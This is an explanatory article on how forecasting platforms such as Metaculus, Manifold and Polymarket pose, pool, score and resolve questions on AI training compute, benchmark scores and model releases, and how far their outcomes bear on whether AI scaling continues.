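# Forecasting questions on training compute, benchmark scores and model releases as tests of AI scaling

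## Forecasting platforms, and what it means for AI scaling to continue

A forecasting platform is a website that combines many people's estimates of how likely a future event is into a single figure, called the pooled forecast. Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket are three well-known examples. All three host questions about artificial intelligence, such as how much computation the largest training runs will use, when a model will reach a given score on a standard test, and when a company will release its next model. Each question has written rules and a date, so most eventually get an answer. Most of the more sweeping forecasts about AI have not been resolved yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

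The narrower questions therefore seem to test the broad claim that AI keeps improving as developers train larger models. How well they do so depends on how a platform arrives at its forecast, who decides the answer, and what exactly "scaling continues" means.

### Writing the question

Suppose somebody wants to know whether any AI model will score at least 90% on a certain benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking the answers) before 1 January 2028. The answer could depend on whether the developer's own figure counts or only an independent tester's, whether the model may search the web or try each problem ten times, and what happens if the test's maintainers correct errors in it halfway through 2027. The resolution criteria are the written rules meant to settle these points. They usually name a resolution source, which is the page, dataset or body used to decide the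 outcome.

Any registered Metaculus user can propose a question, and moderators then edit it and decide whether to publish it. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to settle. This favours outcomes that somebody publishes as a number, so benchmark scores are much easier to ask about than the size of a secret training run.

On Manifold, by contrast, anyone can open a market on any topic, write its rules and later change them. In *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, a Manifold market on a then-unreleased OpenAI model, the creator changed the answer ranges after trading had begun, and a trader who had bought shares under the old ranges sold them. On Polymarket, each market has rules that specify the resolution source, the end date and how edge cases are handled. Polymarket warns users that the title only describes the question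 and that the rules determine how it resolves. The same warning applies to anyone who quotes a Polymarket price from the title alone.

### From opinions to a number

Metaculus pools individual forecasts rather than running a market. A forecaster on the benchmark question enters a probability between 0.1% and 99.9% and can change it at any time. The site then takes the median, or middle value, of all current forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. Metaculus illustrates this with three invented forecasters. Alex says 80% and Bailey 60%, so the pooled forecast starts at 70%. It drops to 60% when Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and to 50% when Bailey withdraws after the third day. The pooled forecast has fallen by twenty points although nobody changed their mind. One departure matters far less with hundreds of forecasters, but many AI questions attract only a small number, and a small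 change in the pooled forecast on such a question may reflect who took part that week.

Forecasters get points for accuracy, and the formula rewards them for stating what they really believe. For a yes/no question, the site's Baseline score at any moment is

100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0 either way. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works through the case of someone who thinks Yes has an 80% chance. Entering 80% brings +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No, an expected score of about +28. Entering 90% to look bold brings +85 or −232, and the expectation falls to about +21. A second measure, the Peer score, compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. Some tournaments add cash prizes, but otherwise the reward is reputation.

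Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole planned life of a question, and if the question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero. This annoys forecasters who were right, but it matters for questions with a deadline. A model can score 90% on any day before 2028, which would resolve the question as Yes, whereas No becomes certain only at the end. Without the zeros, forecasters could improve their score by starting near 100%, when only a Yes can end the question, and lowering the forecast later.

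Manifold and Polymarket derive their forecasts from trading. A Yes share in the benchmark market pays one unit of currency if the answer is Yes and nothing otherwise. If the share costs 0.60 and a trader believes the true chance is 70%, buying it brings an expected profit of 0.10. The purchase also pushes the price up, and others buy or sell until nobody sees a trade worth making. The price at that point serves as the pooled forecast.

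Manifold uses play money called mana. Every new user gets 1,000 mana, which can't be converted to cash. Some trades go through an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy, so even a market with a handful of traders displays a confident-looking percentage. Manifold tells users that a single large bet can shift the probability a lot when a market has little money in it.

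Polymarket traders bet real money, and each winning share redeems for $1. This gives them a stronger reason to research the question. It also means that people who bet more have more influence on the price, whereas a forecaster's wealth doesn't affect their weight in the Metaculus median.

For "when" and "how much" questions, Metaculus lets each forecaster spread probability over a range of dates or values, often with an open end for "later than this" or "more than this". A pooled median of March 2028 means that the crowd puts half its probability before that month and half after it, not that it expects the event in that month. Markets more often divide the range into intervals. The GPT-5 market had six, and in mid-2025 its traders gave the most popular one a 31% probability. Polymarket also offers series of contracts on the same event with successive deadlines, and each contract resolves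 separately.

### Who decides the answer

When the deadline passes on Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve the question. They follow the text of the resolution criteria, which overrides the background section if the two conflict. If the resolution source is defunct or inadequate, Metaculus tries to find a functional equivalent, unless the criteria forbid it. The administrators can also reverse a resolution they later find to be wrong. These rules leave them real discretion, though they have no bet on the result.

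On Manifold, a market's creator resolves it and may use personal judgement. Moderators step in only in exceptional cases. Under Manifold's guide for moderators, they may correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but should leave one that is defensible, "even if poorly". Creators can trade in their own markets, and one who gains a lot from a doubtful resolution gets a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. If the creator has disappeared and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must all agree on an interpretation. Two Manifold markets on the same benchmark and date can therefore resolve differently without anyone breaking a rule, so it helps to check who created a market before citing it.

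Polymarket uses an outside system, the UMA oracle, to decide how a question resolves. Here, an oracle is a service that reports facts about the world to a blockchain, and UMA is called "optimistic" because it accepts an answer unless somebody objects. As Polymarket describes the process, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to dispute it by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market resolves, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. If somebody does, a new round starts with a new proposal. If somebody disputes that proposal too, there is a debate of 24 to 48 hours, and then holders of UMA's token vote for about two days, with votes weighted by tokens. Polymarket may publish clarifications of the rules during the process, but these are not supposed to change the question's basic intent.

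In June 2026 a contract on Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, went through all of these steps. Traders had bet on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. Polymarket then posted a clarification that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify. Two proposals to resolve the contract as No were both disputed, and in the final vote 98.6% of the voting power backed No (The Block, *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 2026). Galaxy (2026), a financial firm that held Yes shares, called the clarification a retroactive rule change.

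Galaxy had money at stake, but the original wording does seem to support it, since the contract was to pay if Strategy sold by the deadline and didn't require an announcement by then. Galaxy adds that UMA voters have never overturned one of Polymarket's clarifications. If so, the vote mostly ratifies the platform's own reading. AI questions can have the same problem, because a developer may finish a training run in December and describe it in March, or never. If the criteria don't specify whether the event or its disclosure must fall before the deadline, somebody has to decide that afterwards.

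### Voided questions

When no answer to a question is defensible, the platform closes it without one. Metaculus labels such a question Ambiguous if the facts are too uncertain, for instance because reports conflict or the expected data never appeared. It labels the question Annulled if the facts are clear but the question no longer fits them, for instance because a data source changed its method and the criteria didn't allow for that. Metaculus introduced this distinction in April 2023, and older questions of both kinds are labeled Ambiguous. Neither kind counts toward forecasters' scores.

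When a Manifold market resolves N/A, traders get their mana back, and anyone who had already sold shares at a profit loses that profit, which can push an account below zero. Only moderators and staff can resolve a market this way, and Manifold tells creators not to count on it when they write a market. The GPT-5 market's rules still included a similar outcome, in which the market would resolve "ambiguously" if OpenAI had not released the model by the end of 2027.

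Polymarket has no exact counterpart to an N/A resolution. After the deadline, a market there can resolve to Yes, No or "Unknown / 50-50", which splits the payout between the two sides, according to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*. The platform can also refund traders at its discretion, usually because of faulty rules, late posting or rule changes after launch, according to Polymarket Guide's *Refunds*. A 50-50 result looks like an answer in a table of resolved markets, but we learn no more about AI from it than from an N/A.

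### What it means for scaling to continue

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total FLOP its developer used for the final training run, excluding earlier experiments. Many writers use "compute" more loosely. Sarma and colleagues, for example, use it to mean computing resources in general, including hardware. A forecast about compute in one sense may not hold for the other.

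The totals take some getting used to. A hundred thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Traders in Manifold's GPT-5 market put roughly four fifths of their probability between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁷. An older unit, the petaFLOPS-day, is 10¹⁵ operations per second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so 10²⁶ FLOP is about 1.16 million of them. (FLOPS with a capital S is a speed, operations per second. People mix the two up constantly.)

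Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a huge body of text and other data. Post-training then shapes how it behaves and reasons, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. Reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute, so the answer to a question about "the compute used to train" a model may be lower if post-training is excluded.

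The claim that scaling continues means that developers keep making larger training runs and that these runs keep producing better models, both at about the earlier rate. Either part of the claim can fail alone. Money, chips or electricity could run short while each extra FLOP remained as useful as before, or developers could keep making larger runs with little improvement in the models. Progress alone doesn't prove the claim, since better data or methods can improve a model without more compute.

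"The earlier rate" needs care in the second part, because the gains were never proportional to the compute. The regularities known as scaling laws concern the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In a common form,

L = E + a·C^(−b),

where L is the loss, C the training compute, E a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b constants that researchers fit to data. Take b = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute then cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by 11% again. Each step costs ten times as much as the last and buys slightly less. That is the law holding, and people who point to diminishing returns as proof that scaling has failed have misread what it predicts. A benchmark score is a different quantity again. It can sit near zero for years, shoot up within months and then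 flatten because there are no marks left to win, all while the loss declines smoothly.

A scaling wall means that, for some lasting reason, more compute stops producing worthwhile gains. For example, a developer might complete a training run ten times larger than its previous one, find the model barely better, and get the same result after trying other data and training methods. One disappointing model would not be enough to show a wall, since a bug or a poor choice of data can spoil a run of any size.

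A slowdown is temporary and can happen even if the returns to compute have not fallen. One trader in the GPT-5 market cited a trend of frontier models' compute doubling about every five months. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes around 17 months. If a chip shortage stretches the doubling time to ten months, the same increase takes around 33 months, and a question with a two-year deadline resolves No.

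## What a resolved question can show about scaling

Suppose a model scores 90% on the benchmark before 2028, and the question resolves Yes. We would expect this if scaling continues, but better data and methods could produce the same score even if scaling hits a wall. The Yes supports continued scaling only to the extent that it was more likely if scaling continued than if it hit a wall.

### How far an answer should move a belief

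Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and in its odds form the rule is

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | scaling continues) / P(answer | wall).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The answer supports continued scaling if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is no evidence either way if it is exactly 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out that people who start from different beliefs can still agree on the likelihoods, for instance if they know how often such results occur when the hypothesis is true. Nobody has a set of past scaling walls from which to estimate such frequencies, so for AI the likelihoods are matters of judgement too.

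Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds between continued scaling and a wall, treating these for now as the only possibilities. The forecaster gives a Yes an 80% chance if scaling continues and a 30% chance if there is a wall. A Yes then multiplies the odds of continued scaling by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, which raises its probability from 50% to about 73%. A No multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, which lowers the probability to about 22%, so either answer leaves considerable doubt.

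A second Yes with the same probabilities would raise 73% to 88% if the two answers are independent once we know whether there is a wall. Often they aren't. One strong model can pass thresholds on five benchmarks in a week, and counting that as five separate confirmations would badly overstate the evidence.

A forecaster who counts a score reached on time as evidence for scaling must count a missed one as evidence against it, not as a mere delay. Anyone who expects to become more confident whichever way the question resolves should already be more confident. The forecaster in the example expects a Yes with probability 55%, which would raise the belief to 73%, while a No would lower it to 22%. The expected belief after the question resolves is therefore 0.55 × 73% + 0.45 × 22%, or about 50%, the same as before.

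### Questions worth asking

A high likelihood ratio doesn't make a question useful if the telling answer hardly ever comes. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, test how well language models write informative forecasting questions, and they use a measure that allows for this, the value of information. Write w for the belief in continued scaling before the answer, w₁ and w₀ for the belief after a Yes and after a No, and q for the probability of a Yes. Then

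value of information = H(w) − q·H(w₁) − (1 − q)·H(w₀),

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty.

The example question provides about 0.19 bits of information on average. A much harder threshold might have a 5% chance of a Yes under continued scaling and a 0.5% chance under a wall. A Yes would then be far stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10. But the question would provide only about 0.016 bits on average, because it would almost certainly resolve No and leave the forecaster at 49% on continued scaling.

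Popular questions are not necessarily informative. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared the AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two platforms with questions built from expert interviews. Eight highly skilled forecasters estimated how each answer would change their belief about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Among questions resolving by 2030, those built from interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The factor of nine doesn't carry over to scaling, because the panel was small and the study was about extinction. But a platform could use the same method by asking its forecasters, before a question resolves, what they would conclude about scaling from each possible answer.

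Small differences in a question's wording can greatly change how much forecasters learn from its resolution. One of the Polymarket questions that Dai and colleagues used was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. When French authorities announced the arrest of two suspects, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, a move that amounted to 0.135 bits. A model-written question on whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect resolved with that announcement. Another model's question also required charges, which came four days later, after traders had absorbed the news, and the price move around them amounted to 0.002 bits. Similarly, when an AI question resolves on an independent tester's result, the developer's announcement has already moved people's beliefs, and the resolution adds little unless the tester disagrees.

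### Reading a price backwards

Most people see these questions before they resolve, and may read a 60% chance of reaching the score as 60% confidence in scaling. With only two possibilities, the forecast p is a mixture,

p = w·a + (1 − w)·b,

where a is the chance of a Yes if scaling continues and b the chance if there is a wall. Solving for the belief gives

w = (p − b)/(a − b).

With p = 0.6, a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, w is 0.6, which equals the price only by coincidence. If traders think better methods alone would give an even chance of reaching the score, b is 0.5, and the same price implies a w of only 0.33. So a trader who is fairly confident in scaling and a trader who thinks a wall is more likely can both find 0.6 a fair price, and we can't tell from the price alone which is more typical.

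Price changes are ambiguous too. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 could mean that w went from 0.6 to 0.8, or that w stayed at 0.6 while a promising new method raised b from 0.3 to 0.55.

Dividing by a − b also magnifies any error in p. If a − b is 0.3, a three-point error in the price produces a ten-point error in w. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) shows that the price equals the traders' average belief if they have logarithmic utility and their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs. If wealth and beliefs are correlated, the price is a wealth-weighted average instead. With other common utility functions, the gap between the price and the average belief is generally very small for prices between $0.20 and $0.80 and grows as the price approaches $0 or $1.

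The extreme case is a market of traders who don't mind risk at all and stake everything they have. At a price of $0.33, a given sum buys twice as many Yes shares as No shares, so the market balances only if twice as many people bet on No as on Yes. Suppose a third of the traders put the chance at 35% and the rest at 5%. The price would still be about $0.33, although the average belief is 15%.

*Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) models traders who deal with an automated market maker, which Manifold also uses. If the traders have another attitude to risk, exponential utility, the price settles at the rescaled geometric mean of their beliefs. For two traders at 90% and 50%, that is 75%, rather than the simple average of 70%. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of contracts on economic statistics, notes that real prices also contain risk premia, fees, bid-ask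 spreads and stale quotes. Distant deadlines can distort prices further because, as Sarma and colleagues mention, bettors' money is tied up until the question resolves. Few people will lock up 97 cents for four years to earn 3, so a price of 3% can persist even if hardly anyone thinks the event is that likely.

But for a well-traded question in the middle of the range, not knowing a and b is probably a much bigger problem than any of this.

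### Compute and scores together

A benchmark question records only whether scores rose. Adding what happened to the largest training runs gives four outcomes.

| Largest training runs | Benchmark scores | What the outcome supports |
|---|---|---|
| Grow | Rise | Continued scaling, though better methods may account for part of the gain |
| Grow | Stall | A wall, if it happens repeatedly and the benchmark still has room for improvement |
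| Stall | Rise | Better methods at constant compute, with no test of what larger runs would bring |
| Stall | Stall | A slowdown in compute, or developers who stopped because they expected a wall |

A Yes on the benchmark question is compatible with both rows in which scores rise, so anyone who cites it as evidence for scaling also needs to know what happened to compute. The last row is the hardest to interpret because developers choose how much to spend and can run smaller trials first. If the trials go badly, they may never do the large training run, and a limit to scaling would then look to outsiders like a shortage of money or chips.

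### Missed dates

A single missed date can't distinguish a wall from a slowdown if a miss is about equally likely under both. Suppose the forecaster splits the other 50% evenly between the two, and puts the chance of a Yes by the first date at 30% under either one. Suppose also that there is a second date two years later, and that after a first miss, the chance of reaching the score by then is 80% if scaling continues or has only slowed down, and 20% if there is a wall.

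| | At the start | First date missed | Reached by second date | Second date missed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued scaling | 50% | 22% | 31% | 10% |
| Slowdown | 25% | 39% | 55% | 18% |
| Wall | 25% | 39% | 14% | 72% |

The first miss hurts continued scaling but leaves slowdown and wall level with each other. Only the second date separates them.

Before any date arrives, a series of contracts can also show what traders expect. Suppose the prices for reaching a score by three successive year-ends are 40%, 60% and 65%. If the score has not been reached by the second year-end, the chance of reaching it in the third year is (65 − 60)/(100 − 60), or about 13%, so traders think a late score probably won't arrive that year. If the third price is 85% instead, the chance is about 63%, and they think it probably will.

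The forecast for the next date alone can mislead. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, imagine somebody looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk at all has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both are 33%. *Hope Function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to checking year after year whether anyone has created AI. With a benchmark, likewise, a higher forecast for next year can go together with less confidence that the score will ever come. (This depends on the drawers being equally likely. If the early years were the best bets to begin with, both numbers may fall.)

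However, contracts in a series are not separate tests, because if a model reaches the score in the first year, all the later contracts also resolve Yes. Dai and colleagues kept only one Polymarket market per event to avoid near-copies, and that step alone cut their sample from 1,063 markets to 519.

### Conditional questions

A more direct question would be whether a model will reach score Y within a year if a developer makes a training run above X FLOP. Metaculus has a format for this, the conditional pair. The parent question is whether the run happens, and the child question is whether a model then reaches the score. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves Yes and another if it resolves No. In the example in Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, forecasters gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would be below $1 trillion by 2025 if Microsoft's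 search engine, Bing, reached a 5% market share by March 2024, and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true. Metaculus' question series *Conditional Trees* (2024) uses the same format to link four nearer-term indicators to the extinction question that McCaslin and colleagues studied.

Making a forecast conditional on a training run removes much of the difficulty in interpreting slowdowns. If a chip shortage prevents the run, the forecast goes unscored and doesn't count as a failed prediction. If the run happens and the benchmark score is lower than forecast, the result is evidence against the predicted returns to compute, and a chip shortage can't explain it.

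But a gap between the two forecasts doesn't measure what the extra compute achieves. *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, a critique of using prediction markets to choose policies, argues that a conditional market estimates the probability of A given B, not what would happen if somebody did B. For example, people with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, largely because they also tend to be richer, thinner and healthier.

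The same can happen with training runs. Suppose there is an even chance that a developer has excellent methods. If it does, it makes the big run with probability 80% and reaches the score with probability 75%, whether or not it makes the run. If it doesn't, the probabilities are 20% and 25%. Well-informed forecasters would then give the developer a 65% chance of reaching the score if the run happens and 35% if it doesn't, although the run has no effect on the score. A question about two models that one developer trained in nearly the same way, with different amounts of compute, would come closer to isolating the effect of compute, but it would need figures that developers often keep private.

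### Answers that never arrive

Voided questions would do little harm if they were a random sample. Suppose instead that developers are most secretive about their largest runs, and that twenty questions each ask whether a different run exceeded some compute threshold. Ten of the runs did. The developers disclose the compute of eight of the smaller runs but only two of the larger ones, so the platform voids the other ten questions.

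Two of the ten resolved questions (20%) came out Yes, when the true share is 50%. A crowd that forecast 50% every time had the rate exactly right but looks far too optimistic. If the rules count an undisclosed run as a No instead of voiding the question, the Yes share falls further, to two out of twenty (10%).

The error also affects how people interpret benchmark results. If scores rise while most of the resolved compute questions came out No, the gains appear to come from better methods at constant compute, even though larger training runs may have caused them.

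Dai and colleagues gave unresolvable questions a value of zero rather than dropping them, since a model could otherwise gain by writing vague ones. But they dropped a few markets that depended on AI leaderboards because their automated resolver had trouble getting the data. A dataset can therefore lose AI questions even when its makers are watching for bias from dropped questions.

In the example, eight of the ten voided questions concerned runs above the threshold, so learning that a question was voided should raise the probability of a large run from 50% to 80%. In practice, nobody knows the disclosure rates required for this calculation. It would be more honest to report the share of runs above the threshold as a range, from 10% if all the voided questions are counted as No to 60% if they are all counted as Yes.

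## Questions on the size and cost of the largest training run

Continued scaling requires larger training runs, and forecasters have been trying to predict the size of the largest one since at least 2019. The questions first measured size in petaFLOPS-days and later in FLOP, and some are about the cost in dollars instead. Few developers publish these figures, so most results depend on estimates, mainly from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of more than 3,700 AI models.

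### The trend of 2018

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, increasing more than 300,000-fold (quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*). At the time, Metaculus had a separate site for AI questions, including two on the maximum compute, in petaFLOPS-days, that any published AI system would have used in training by mid-2019 and by mid-2020.

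The forecasters on that site were a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) gives their average log score as 1.766 on 11 numerical questions from late 2019 and early 2020. That is better than the zero they would have scored by spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, but below the average of 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus.

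A yes/no question on the main site shows how the trend could mislead. Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019) had a deadline of the end of 2019. The threshold was about 6.02 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 7,000 petaFLOPS-days. The 68 forecasters gave a 70% chance of Yes, but the question resolved No.

A 70% forecast was, if anything, cautious given OpenAI's trend. The largest system on OpenAI's chart was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from late 2017, at around 1,800 petaFLOPS-days. Two more doublings would have passed the threshold in about seven months. But even GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, used only about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what the question required. Events forecast at 70% should fail to happen three times in ten, so one No is little evidence against the forecasters, but it is better evidence against the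 3.5-month doubling, which had clearly stopped.

### Maximum compute, date by date

In January 2021 Metaculus opened *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), a group of questions with the same wording and different dates. It drew 77 forecasters before closing to new forecasts in March 2025, and the last question is due to resolve at the end of 2030.

| | petaFLOPS-days | FLOP |
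|---|---|---|
| First date, lower quartile of the forecast | 7,718 | 6.7 × 10²³ |
| First date, median | 16,980 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| First date, upper quartile | 37,330 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| First date, result | 13,500 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Second date, result | 31,700 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Third date, result | 321,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Last date, lower quartile | 7.02 million | 6.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Last date, median | 71.9 million | 6.2 × 10²⁷ |
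| Last date, upper quartile | 1.1 billion | 9.5 × 10²⁸ |

A maximum "ever used" can't fall, which puts the three results in order, and known models narrow down when each applied. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the first result must belong to an earlier date. The second falls between PaLM and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10²⁵. The third falls between GPT-4 and Grok-3, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶. (This assumes that Metaculus resolved the questions with figures close to these.)

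Metaculus had 43 forecasters for the first date. The result was about 20% below their median and well inside the middle half of the forecast, which is good for a quantity that can grow several-fold in a year. The record then roughly doubled by the second date and rose tenfold between the second and the third, despite any limits critics saw in 2021.

The forecast for the last date is much harder to prove wrong. Its middle half runs from 6.1 × 10²⁶ to 9.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a factor of more than 150, so it includes both a record barely above today's and one almost 200 times as large as today's. Anyone using this question to test scaling would have to look at where in the range the result falls, since landing inside it is very little evidence by itself.

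In a later Metaculus group, forecasters predict the highest *estimated* computation, in FLOP, used in large training runs by various years. The group had 91 forecasters in October 2025 and 98 by June 2026. The older group's questions depend on a fact that a developer may never reveal, whereas outsiders can publish an estimate. The newer group should therefore have fewer voided questions, but its forecasters have to predict what the estimator will do as well as what developers will do. Metaculus has displayed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the group's headline figure, which happens to equal Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Because the group has a separate answer for each year, the headline figure can't be interpreted without knowing its year.

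Some questions on the subject have too few forecasters to be useful as evidence. Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* concerns the size of the largest training run before a year of explosive growth in gross world product. Its median was 3.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with seven forecasters and 5.5 × 10³⁰ with eight. The small number of forecasters could explain this fifteenfold change without any event in AI.

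### The cost in dollars

Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) asks for the cost in millions of dollars for each year. The question group opened in June 2023 and has had 25 forecasters, 17 of whom forecast the first year to resolve. That year was probably 2023, because the result was on the site by late 2024. The median forecast was $127.7 million, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from $60 million to $214 million. The result was $178 million, so the median was about 28% too low, though the result again fell within the middle half.

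For three later years, Metaculus has shown medians of $379 million, $873 million and about $1 billion. The last median is the least informative because $1 billion is also the top of the scale. Forecasters can put probability on "more than $1 billion", but they cannot indicate whether they expect a run to cost $3 billion or $30 billion.

Forecasters did worse in an earlier and much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. One question asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among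 experts. The $178 million on Metaculus is about five times the first figure and three times the second. The two questions may define cost differently, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

One team in the tournament observed that training costs seemed to have been stuck around $10 million for several years. Another noted that the largest run in 2021 would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion if the old trend had held, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or to a shortage of text. One team expected GPT-4 not to be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is about 36 times that. A few forecasters argued instead that rich companies in strong competition would spend far more once AI made money.

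These arguments were sensible, but most of them assumed that a pause would continue. Forecasters in 2019 had expected a steep trend to continue just as it flattened, and those in 2022 expected the flat period to last just before spending jumped. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a follow-up on 38 resolved XPT questions, found that individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. That method is hard to apply to training runs because the forecast depends so much on the year the trend starts.

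Prieto found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with 69 resolved questions *over*estimated progress on compute. This may not contradict the earlier results, because the compute category covered things like chip performance per dollar and the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, many of which do little AI work. The size of a training run is the money spent multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. Forecasters can be too optimistic about FLOP per dollar and too pessimistic about spending, in which case the errors partly cancel and their forecasts of total compute may look accurate.

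### How Epoch AI estimates compute

When a developer reports the training compute, Epoch enters that figure. Otherwise, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, it prefers to count the operations. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (one of the model's adjustable internal numbers) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes six FLOP per parameter per token. Hence

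C = 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. In a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number in use.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Developers rarely publish it, and Epoch has a figure for 63 of 3,731 models.

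Llama 2-70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, allows both calculations. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it once through 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Meta also reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. With an assumed utilisation of 40%,

1,720,320 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

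The two answers differ by only about 9%, but assuming 30% or 50% utilisation would change the second to 5.8 × 10²³ or 9.7 × 10²³.

Epoch rates the Llama 2 record "Confident", its best grade, meaning a 90% interval that extends a factor of three either way. Around the estimate of 7.7 × 10²³, the interval runs from 2.6 × 10²³ to 2.3 × 10²⁴. The true error for a model this well documented is surely much smaller, but the grade also covers models with less information. "Likely" means a factor of ten either way and "Speculative" a factor of 31. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a disclosed number of chips and days would be graded "Confident", a detailed leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast "Likely", and a comparison with models of similar ability "Speculative".

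That comparison is the third method, which Epoch uses when a developer reveals almost nothing. For each of many benchmarks, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute. It uses each curve to estimate the compute that would normally produce the score of the developer's model, then takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model, at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the actual figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴, and the largest Llama 3 model at 2.6 × 10²⁵ when the actual figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵.

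The method has become less accurate because better training methods let newer models reach a given score with less compute, so curves fitted to older models overestimate the compute used. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which get part of their score from extra computation while answering. For OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch judged only that training had probably taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

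If someone infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, that estimate can't be used to test whether larger runs produce better models. A model that improved through better methods alone would appear to have used more compute. Epoch AI tells users to exclude such estimates from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute, but a forecasting question doesn't exclude them unless its author writes that into the resolution criteria.

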